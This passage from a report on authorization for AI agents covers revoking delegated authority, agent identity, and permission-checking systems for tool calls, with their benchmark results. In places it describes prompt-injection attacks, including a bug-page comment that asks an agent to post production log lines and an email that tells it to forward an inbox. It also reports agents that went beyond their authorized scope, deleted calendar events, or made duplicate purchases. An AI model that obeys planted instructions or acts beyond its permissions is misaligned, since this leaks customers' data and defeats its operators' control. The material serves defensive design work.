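The intersection rule has to use current permissions, which may change while an agent is working. Token exchange doesn't solve this by itself. Jones and colleagues say that an exchange creates no tight link between the original token and the new one, and that the protocol doesn't generally pass on a revocation. A token issued just before Dana loses her access may therefore keep working until it expires. If tokens lasted only one minute, the old access would end soon, because the server could refuse to issue the next token.

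Short-lived tokens don't stop work that another system has already accepted. Suppose Dana asks the agent at 5 p.m. to deploy version 4.3 to staging at 2 a.m., and the agent places a job in the deployment service's queue. At 6 p.m. Dana moves to another team and loses her staging permissions. An administrator cancels the agent's task, revokes its token and sees the agent's program exit. The work appears to have been stopped, but the job is still in the queue, and the service deploys version 4.3 at 2 a.m.

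Zhu and Wang (2026) start from a similar case in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*. In both the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between agents, cancelling a task is a request that relies on the recipient's cooperation. An acknowledgment doesn't prove that every job and message the task created has stopped. They cite earlier research that found some agent frameworks left cancelled work running or executed it again.

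Their goal is to establish that nothing can use the withdrawn authority to start a new action. Applied to Dana's job, their method has four stages:

1. A central ledger retires Dana's current grant, say number 1, so that nobody can create new tokens or tasks under it.
2. Each service puts up a fence, meaning that it refuses any action that still depends on grant 1.
3. The services account for outstanding jobs, messages and reservations, and match every message that one service sent with a final acknowledgment from the one that received it.
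4. A checker decides whether the authority is fully closed, still open or impossible to determine.

Matching the messages matters because two services can each report being idle while a job is in transit between them. A missing report never counts as success. If a service offers no fence and no reliable way to check what it is doing, the result stays undetermined.

The method also avoids stopping other people's work. If Luis independently requested the same staging deployment, it could continue, but only after the system had formally moved it to his grant. Deleting Dana's name from the job wouldn't be enough. When an action needs two people's authority, the system requires both grants, so a production release that depends on Dana's request and Luis's approval should stop if either person loses the relevant permission before the release.

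Zhu and Wang built the system and ran 17 test cases. Seven of them tested whether an action would still succeed if a worker process had already scheduled it when the system intervened.

| Control | Cases | The scheduled action |
|---|---|---|
| The worker acknowledges a cancellation | 2 | Succeeded in both |
| The ledger retires the grant, but the service has no fence | 1 | Succeeded |
| The ledger retires the grant and the service has a fence | 2 | Failed in both |
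| The same, but the system restarts before the attempt | 1 | Failed |
| The same, but a second process starts with outdated records | 1 | Failed |

The other ten cases covered problems such as missing reports, messages in transit and an attempt to use one grant where an action needed two. All 17 cases ended as Zhu and Wang had specified. A separately written checker produced the same result in every case. It also rejected all 44 records that Zhu and Wang had altered to hide a violation.

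These numbers show that the program follows its design, and the comparison identifies the fence as the part that stops a late action. They don't estimate how often withdrawn authority still works in real companies. Zhu and Wang chose the cases and the correct answers themselves, ran everything locally, and used harmless records in place of real actions. Both are affiliated with universities and with a company, Accentrust. The method depends on providers adding fences and reporting what remains, but the tests involved no outside provider.

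Even a working fence doesn't take effect everywhere at once. In one test, a service accepted an action after the grant had ended but before the service's fence was up. The system allowed this but required a receipt. Closing the authority also doesn't undo actions that have already succeeded.

The release agent's company can get much of the benefit without a central ledger, since its queued deployments all go through one service. That service can check at 2 a.m. whether Dana still has permission and refuse the job if she doesn't. The full method is more useful when a task spreads across several providers, but that is also when one of them is most likely to lack a fence.

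### Service account, delegate or third kind of principal

Sam's request and Dana's queued job raise the question of what sort of principal an agent is. People broadly agree that an agent shouldn't impersonate its user. South calls for delegation in which the agent proves its limited authority and remains distinguishable from the person, and Ibrahim and Li want agents to have a distinct identity. But people disagree about what that identity should mean.

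On one view, an agent is another program and should have the same kind of identity as a service account or workload. SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), a digital-identity software company's response to NIST, compares agents with workloads that run in containers (isolated environments for programs). Existing systems can handle such identities, and the agent can work when no user is present. But a service account alone is what gave Sam the production logs. SpruceID's proposal therefore also includes a chain of delegation leading back to a legally responsible person.

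Others see an agent mainly as its user's delegate. Ibrahim and Li take the strictest position, that agents "must function only with a user delegation". Pindrop, a security company, told NIST that the central problem is keeping actions taken on people's behalf attributable and under control. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* reports a request for standard ways to bind an agent to the human who authorized it, so that a shop could tell a customer's agent from a malicious bot.

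Treating the agent as a delegate works well for Sam but poorly for the agent's night work. When the agent checks production logs at 3 a.m., it isn't working for anyone in particular. The company could name Dana as the person who delegated the job, but then the work would stop when she left, just as it would if the agent used her token.

Agents don't need a new class of identity, because workload identity establishes which program is making a request, however that program decides what to do. Aegis Labs (2026), a little-known group, argued in its submission to NIST that agents are a third class of actor, distinct from humans and service accounts, and need their own authorization model. The best argument for this view is that an agent chooses its actions while it works, so a fixed list of permissions may fit it badly. That unpredictability is a reason to check the agent's permissions more carefully.

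In NIST's concept paper, Booth and colleagues didn't choose among these views. They asked how to handle work "on behalf of" a user, how to bind an agent's identity to a human's, and whether an agent's identifying information should be fixed or change with the task. They proposed a project based mainly on existing standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE, and limited it at first to agents inside organizations. The comment period ran from February 5 to April 2, 2026. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Identiverse's announcement of a conference session.

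The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which runs the project at NIST, has since published a summary of the comments. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which now uses "SI" (super intelligence) in place of "AI", says the center is still accepting feedback on a rolling basis. In the post on identity, which also draws on the comments, NIST reports that companies and identity providers agree that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to "the user or system operating the agent". The phrase "or system" could cover an agent with no individual user. The post doesn't give the number of responses on each side, so a minority may have disagreed.

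*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), written for the think tank Technology Policy Institute, reviews more than 80 substantive comments filed in a separate NIST inquiry about securing AI agents. The most common position, which Amazon, Microsoft and Hitachi shared, was that NIST should extend its existing security frameworks rather than create a new one. A large group that included Okta, Twilio and GoDaddy wanted agents to have their own identities, with verifiable credentials and limited authority.

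These positions are compatible, since a company can want separate agent identities within the existing frameworks. Microsoft, for example, asked NIST to extend those frameworks, and its own agent identities are a variation on the accounts it already offered for applications.

Commercial interests probably affect the recommendations. GoDaddy, which sells internet domain names, proposed a naming system for agents that relies on them. Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that every other firm may have to build around the design NIST chooses, which would give that design's owner a lasting advantage. They add that a voluntary standard can become hard to avoid once courts, insurers and government buyers use it as a benchmark. The proposals could still be right, but these interests are a reason to ask what each one does that an older kind of account couldn't.

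### Scheduled work and work for a user

Much of the disagreement disappears if the agent's identity can work in two ways. South observes that a single agent may alternate between working independently and acting for a user, as the release agent does. At 3 a.m. it checks production logs because the company wants this done every night. The service-account view is right about this work, and the agent should use its own permissions, limited to the task. When the agent answers Sam at 10 a.m., the delegate view is right that his permissions have to count as well.

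The agent's model must not be able to choose between the two modes. If it could present Sam's request as scheduled work, the log service would ignore Sam's limits and return the production logs. The company therefore runs the agent as two programs with different credentials. The scheduled program has no chat window. The chat program can't obtain the scheduled program's credential, and services refuse the chat program's requests unless the token also identifies a user. Tymshare's first repair was similar, but it left the choice of authority to the program that might be confused.

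A user can still try to get around his own limits by scheduling a job. Sam, who can't read the production logs, might ask the agent to send him a summary of them every night. The job would run on a schedule, but it is still for him, so it has to stay within his permissions. The system should store his identity with the job and check his permissions at each run. Every run would fail, and the agent should tell him so when he makes the request.

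When Dana creates a nightly job that the whole company comes to rely on, the job should no longer depend on her access. The agent's owner can review what the job does and then adopt it as scheduled work. It then runs under the agent's own permissions, so the company can withdraw Dana's access without breaking it. Until the owner adopts it, the job should stop when Dana's access ends.

Even with the modes separated, there is still some reason to treat agents differently from other programs. The release agent's company refuses all approvals from agents, and a service can enforce that rule only if it can recognize an agent. A label for the type of actor, like the one McGuinness would standardize, is enough. The label can apply in both modes, so the company doesn't need a third system of accounts.

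NIST notes that a company has little or no control over the identity of an agent that a member of the public sends to its website. If a customer has given the agent a password, the company may be unable to tell the two apart. The FIDO Alliance, which develops sign-in standards, is looking at credentials that would tie an agent to its user, but this work is at an early stage. Until such credentials are common, a company may see only the customer's login and have no separate agent permissions to intersect with the customer's.

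Some work has no obvious user. If a customer's email starts the release agent, the sender has no permissions inside the company, so strictly intersecting the agent's permissions with the sender's would leave the agent with none. The company could treat the email as a trigger for scheduled work, with permissions for that one task. It shouldn't let the sender's text widen those permissions, because anyone can write an email.

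## Harm within the permissions an agent holds

The release agent can do harm even with its own identity and the right roles. A role determines which operations an agent may perform, not whether a particular operation serves the task. Suppose the company also lets the agent comment on the public page where customers report bugs, a permission outside the original 15. Dana asks it to answer a customer whose upload failed. The agent reads the production log, finds the error and posts the relevant lines, which include another customer's name and email address.

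The agent had permission both to read the log and to comment on the bug page. The leak came from doing both in that order, since a comment written before the agent opened the log couldn't have contained anything from it. The agent wasn't a confused deputy, because Dana may read the logs and post comments herself.

*Beyond OAuth* (2026) finds the same gap in access tokens. A token's scope covers a kind of operation, such as starting a bank transfer, but a user's task implies only one transfer to one recipient. The bank's server can't distinguish that transfer from any other the scope allows.

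### Permitted steps that add up to harm

An attacker can exploit this gap with a prompt injection that asks only for permitted actions. For example, a comment on the bug page might claim that every reply must include the last 50 lines of the production log. Harm can also occur without an attacker. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who asks an assistant to find room on a calendar for a meeting, and the assistant makes room by deleting existing events.

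Several agents can also cause harm together while each stays within its permissions. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, an agent that may buy one item passes the job to two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one, and together they buy two. Retrying after a timeout can have the same result, because the first purchase may have gone through without a confirmation. Zhou and Zhang recommend that before buying an item, an agent check and reserve it in a shared record in one indivisible step. If the outcome of the purchase is unknown, the record should show that the item may already have been bought.

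In 2026, AI agents reached systems outside the scope their operators had authorized, so a company shouldn't rely on an agent to keep to its task on its own. Yet the common frameworks for building agents check little by default. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of several of these frameworks, found that they limit which tools an agent can use but do not authorize each call.

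### Rules on tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that checks every tool call against a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments, and allows or forbids the calls that match. Forbidding rules take precedence, and the program blocks any call that no rule covers. For Dana's request, the rules could let the agent read the production log and comment on that one customer's report.

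Every task needs different rules, so a language model writes them from the user's request, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have changed. The model may propose new rules when a tool returns new information. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. The program accepts a new policy P′ automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that the new policy allows nothing the old one didn't. An SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions of this kind, makes the comparison. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval, either from a person or under a setting chosen in advance.

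In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. At first the agent may only search for that email. One task on the list is to send a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account, so the agent's permissions must be expanded to let it read the emails and post the summary. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the policy narrows to allow messages only to that name. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. No rule allows the agent to send email, so the program blocks the call, and the agent then posts the summary.

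The Slack rule fixes the recipient but accepts any text. That is enough to stop an attacker who wants the data sent elsewhere, but it wouldn't prevent the leak on the bug page, where the agent posts confidential text in the intended place. Progent's rules can also compare text with a pattern, but it would be hard to write one that matches every confidential line.

### Permissions that fit a plan

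Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, start from the agent's plan. The agent lists the calls it intends to make, and a solver looks for the cheapest set of permissions that covers them:

minimize Σ cost(v) · x(v), where every planned call has at least one chosen permission that allows it.

Here x(v) is 1 if the solver chooses permission v and 0 otherwise, and cost(v) is the number of different calls the permission allows. The choice isn't always obvious, because 24 of the 37 operations in Google Calendar can be authorized in more than one way. The user approves any permission the agent doesn't already have, and a separate program holds the real credentials and checks each call.

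Counting calls is a crude way to measure risk. Suppose the release agent only needs to list storage volumes, and two permissions allow this. One covers ten read-only operations, while the other covers listing and deleting volumes. The solver picks the second because it covers fewer operations, even though it allows deletion. Neither permission contains the other, so a rule to choose the narrower one would not settle the choice. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) studies such cases and notes that MiniScope's designers do not discuss whether the solver's answer is the only best one. The solver accepts other measures of risk, though, so the company could assign a very high score to any permission that allows deletion.

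Even a perfect solver can't correct a wasteful plan. Suppose Dana asks why last night's staging deployment failed. The agent could read the staging log, which takes one permission. Or it could deploy the same version in test, restart the server there and compare the two logs, which takes four. MiniScope would correctly find that the second plan needs all four.

Zhou and Zhang therefore argue that least privilege begins with the choice of plan. Among the plans that would do the job well enough, the system should look for a plan π such that

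R(π) ⊆ G,

where R(π) contains the permissions the plan requires and G those the agent already has. The system can ask for more permissions if it finds no such plan. Some plans have no clear ranking, as when one reads more sensitive data inside the company and another sends less sensitive data outside it. In that case, Zhou and Zhang suggest presenting the alternatives with their trade-offs.

### Permissions on the data itself

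Sharma and Grossman's program, AC4A, attaches permissions to data instead of tools. A calendar application, for example, describes its contents as a hierarchy of years, months and days, and translates each call into the permission it requires, such as reading June 2026. AC4A blocks the call unless the user has granted everything it requires. The same permissions apply when an agent works through a web browser, where AC4A masks the parts of a page that the agent may not use.

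In one demonstration, a user let an agent read a calendar for June 2026. AC4A blocked the agent's request to read July and its attempt to add an event on June 29. The agent could then search for flights, but it couldn't book one until the user gave it permission for that flight. AC4A also blocked the agent from reading the user's credit card details.

These results depend on the application describing its calls correctly. If a calendar reports that a call reads January when it reads until mid-February, AC4A will let the agent see two weeks of events the user never agreed to share. Permissions also last until somebody removes them. A user who lets an agent change one event on a certain date has also let it later delete a different event on that date. *CreepScope* (2026) observes that authorizing each call is not the same as maintaining least privilege over an agent's whole lifecycle.

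### Where data came from and where it may go

Progent, MiniScope and AC4A all check calls, but they don't follow the contents of the production log after the agent has read it. Information-flow control does, by attaching a label to data and carrying the label over to anything derived from it. With two labels, public and the higher label confidential, the rules are:

- label(result) = the highest label among the inputs;
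- a destination accepts data only if label(data) ≤ label(destination).

The production log is confidential, so a comment based on it is confidential too. The bug page accepts only public data, so the system blocks the comment even though the agent has permission to read the log and to post comments.

Zhou and Zhang describe two systems of this kind. CaMeL separates planning from data processing and tracks which values depend on which others so that it can check them at each tool call. Fides tracks labels for confidentiality and integrity, meaning how far the system can trust the data. An integrity label could let an agent use a customer's comment as information about a bug without letting the comment determine whether the agent restarts a production server.

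A language model makes this harder because it mixes everything in its context. Once it has read one confidential line, anything it writes might depend on that line, so a cautious system could block every public comment for the rest of the session. Separating planning from data helps, but Shi and colleagues object that CaMeL requires changes to an agent's internal design and makes the agent less useful, and that Fides needs someone to label data sources in advance. They were comparing these systems with their own, but the need for redesign and labeling follows from how CaMeL and Fides work.

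Some information has to get out, or the agent couldn't tell customers anything about a fix. Researchers call the permitted release of confidential data declassification. Zhou and Zhang explain why restricting the form of an answer isn't enough to make declassification safe. If a source may answer only "yes" or "no" to whether a confidential draft can leave the company, the answer contains almost no information but still determines whether the draft is released. The system also has to check that the source has the authority to decide.

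Restrictions can also get lost between systems. In another of their examples, a user lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The policy records this correctly, but the agent's credential only grants general permission to send mail. The mail service can then check the credential correctly and still deliver the summary to Bob. The recipient and content also need to be checked, either by the mail service or before the request reaches it.

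### What the experiments measured

The table compares the evidence for Progent, MiniScope, AC4A and SkillScope. *SkillScope* (2026) examines skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and code for agents. It identified 6,590 of 68,312 real skills (almost 10%) as able to do more than their tasks required, then constrained the excess actions.

| Study and test set | Harmful or excess actions | Completed tasks | Main assumption |
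|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, AgentDojo: banking, Slack, travel and office tasks | Attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | About the same | The user's request is benign, and the attack needs a call the task doesn't |
| Shi and colleagues, ASB: ten kinds of agent and five attack templates | Attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9% | About the same | The same |
| *SkillScope*, tasks that use real skills | Excess actions fell by 88.56% | Preserved | Replaying tasks reveals which actions a skill needs |
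| Zhu and colleagues, model-written requests for ten real applications | Measured the size of permissions, not attacks | Measured delay, which was at most 7% | Services behave as described, and users decide well |
| Sharma and Grossman, a game and a flight booking | Blocked the unpermitted requests shown, with no rate | No rate | The applications' descriptions and the user's grants are correct |

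Only Shi and colleagues give attack success rates before and after. In both their benchmarks, the attacker planted instructions in tool call results, and GPT-4o ran the agent and wrote the policies. Most attacks that still succeeded in ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of tools the task needed.

Their 1.0% figure also leaves out some of the harm most relevant here. They excluded two attacks in the travel tasks that steered the agent toward a different but legitimate hotel, because an attacker who controls the hotel listings could mislead a person just as easily. That is a fair reason, but the attacks still matter here because the user had asked the agent to book a hotel, so no limit on permissions could have prevented the harm. The results show that Progent stops calls a task doesn't need, but they don't show that it prevents misuse of the necessary ones.

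An attack success rate also counts only what happened during the test. Zhou and Zhang argue that an evaluation should count the unauthorized effects that remained possible as well. Suppose the release agent needs to read one log and comment on one bug report, but its policy lets it read all three logs and comment on any of 40 reports. The policy allows 120 combinations (3 × 40), and the task needs only one. If the agent uses only that one, the test records a perfect run, although the other 119 were still available.

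Zhou and Zhang recommend exposing such gaps by changing conditions during a test, for example by withdrawing a permission or having several agents retry a request at once. The test should also distinguish blocked attempts from violations that went through, and record any permitted plans the system wrongly refused.

### The cost of tight permissions

Kim and colleagues describe a general trade-off between an agent's flexibility and its security. If they are right, tight permissions could make agents useless or lead users to grant them full access. Zhu and colleagues observe that people who configure their own agents often grant too much access, because the settings are complex and broad permissions are convenient.

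The measured losses are smaller than this objection suggests. An agent protected by Progent completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent in both benchmarks. In AgentDojo, a cruder defense that could only allow or block whole tools lost more tasks and stopped fewer attacks than Progent, which could allow a tool for one recipient and block it for another.

But AgentDojo was a favorable test. Shi and colleagues let the agent use non-sensitive, read-only tools in every task, so it could usually look up what it needed. Many tasks also had clearly defined goals. The PRISM experiment was less encouraging. A program chose each agent's role before the work began, and agents completed only 78.2% of the tasks. An agent investigating an outage would probably be even harder to restrict in advance, because each log it reads may point to a different server.

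There is less evidence on whether users would grant everything. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope's confirmation rate ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on the user type. If that is the share of requests that need a prompt, a user making 20 requests a day would see about four to 12 prompts, and 12 a day could well lead to approval fatigue. Progent requested less, since only 6% of its policy updates in AgentDojo expanded permissions.

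AC4A has a mode called YOLO, in which a model grants whatever permission the agent lacks and the agent tries again. Sharma and Grossman warn that this isn't secure and recommend it only for experiments or when a record of what happened is enough. A user who is tired of prompts could easily choose it.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring attacks prevented, requests wrongly refused, the burden on users and delay. No study in the table reports all of these. The results so far support tight permissions for tasks with a clear goal, but do not settle whether tight permissions suit long investigations.

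### Policies written by a model

Few companies would write new rules by hand for every task, but a model that writes them can make mistakes. When Zhu and colleagues had models choose the smallest sufficient set of permissions, proprietary models reached 70% to 83% of the best possible score and open-source models 20% to 34%. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that Progent's guarantees depend on correct policies, and that text planted in a tool result may lead the model to loosen a policy when updating it.

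Progent's solver detects such loosening, but this helps only if somebody refuses the change. In the main tests, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every expansion to represent a careless user. The solver therefore blocked nothing, and the 1.0% reflects how well GPT-4o wrote and updated the policies. Attacks designed to trick the model into allowing more tools raised the success rate only slightly. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, but that reviewer was meant to represent a user with strong security awareness.

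A fixed ceiling on an agent's permissions limits the damage when the model is wrong. The release agent's two roles already do this for the company's 15 permissions. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a ceiling for coding agents. The surrounding software sets it for each task before any project text or tool output is available, so planted text can't influence it. Any agents that a coding agent starts get their permissions from within its ceiling.

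*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) adds that an agent's permissions should shrink when the evidence for trusting it no longer applies, and can grow again when the evidence improves, but never beyond the ceiling. For instance, a trading agent tested in calm markets might need human approval for its trades during a crash. Shajari tested the design only with simulated trading.

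Progent also supports fixed policies that the model can't override. A fixed policy is final whether it allows or forbids a call, so the model can't use a task policy to restrict calls that the fixed policy explicitly allows. A company that wants to set only an upper limit on the agent's permissions should use the fixed policy for prohibitions and leave permissions to the task policy.

Limiting individual permissions would not have prevented the leak on the bug page, because the agent was allowed both to read the log and to post the comment. The company replaces the general comment tool with one that accepts only a report number and a version number, checks that both exist, and writes "Fixed in version 4.2" itself. The agent might still name the wrong version, but it can no longer publish a customer's email address. It also can't explain to the customer why the upload failed, so Dana has to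 write that reply.
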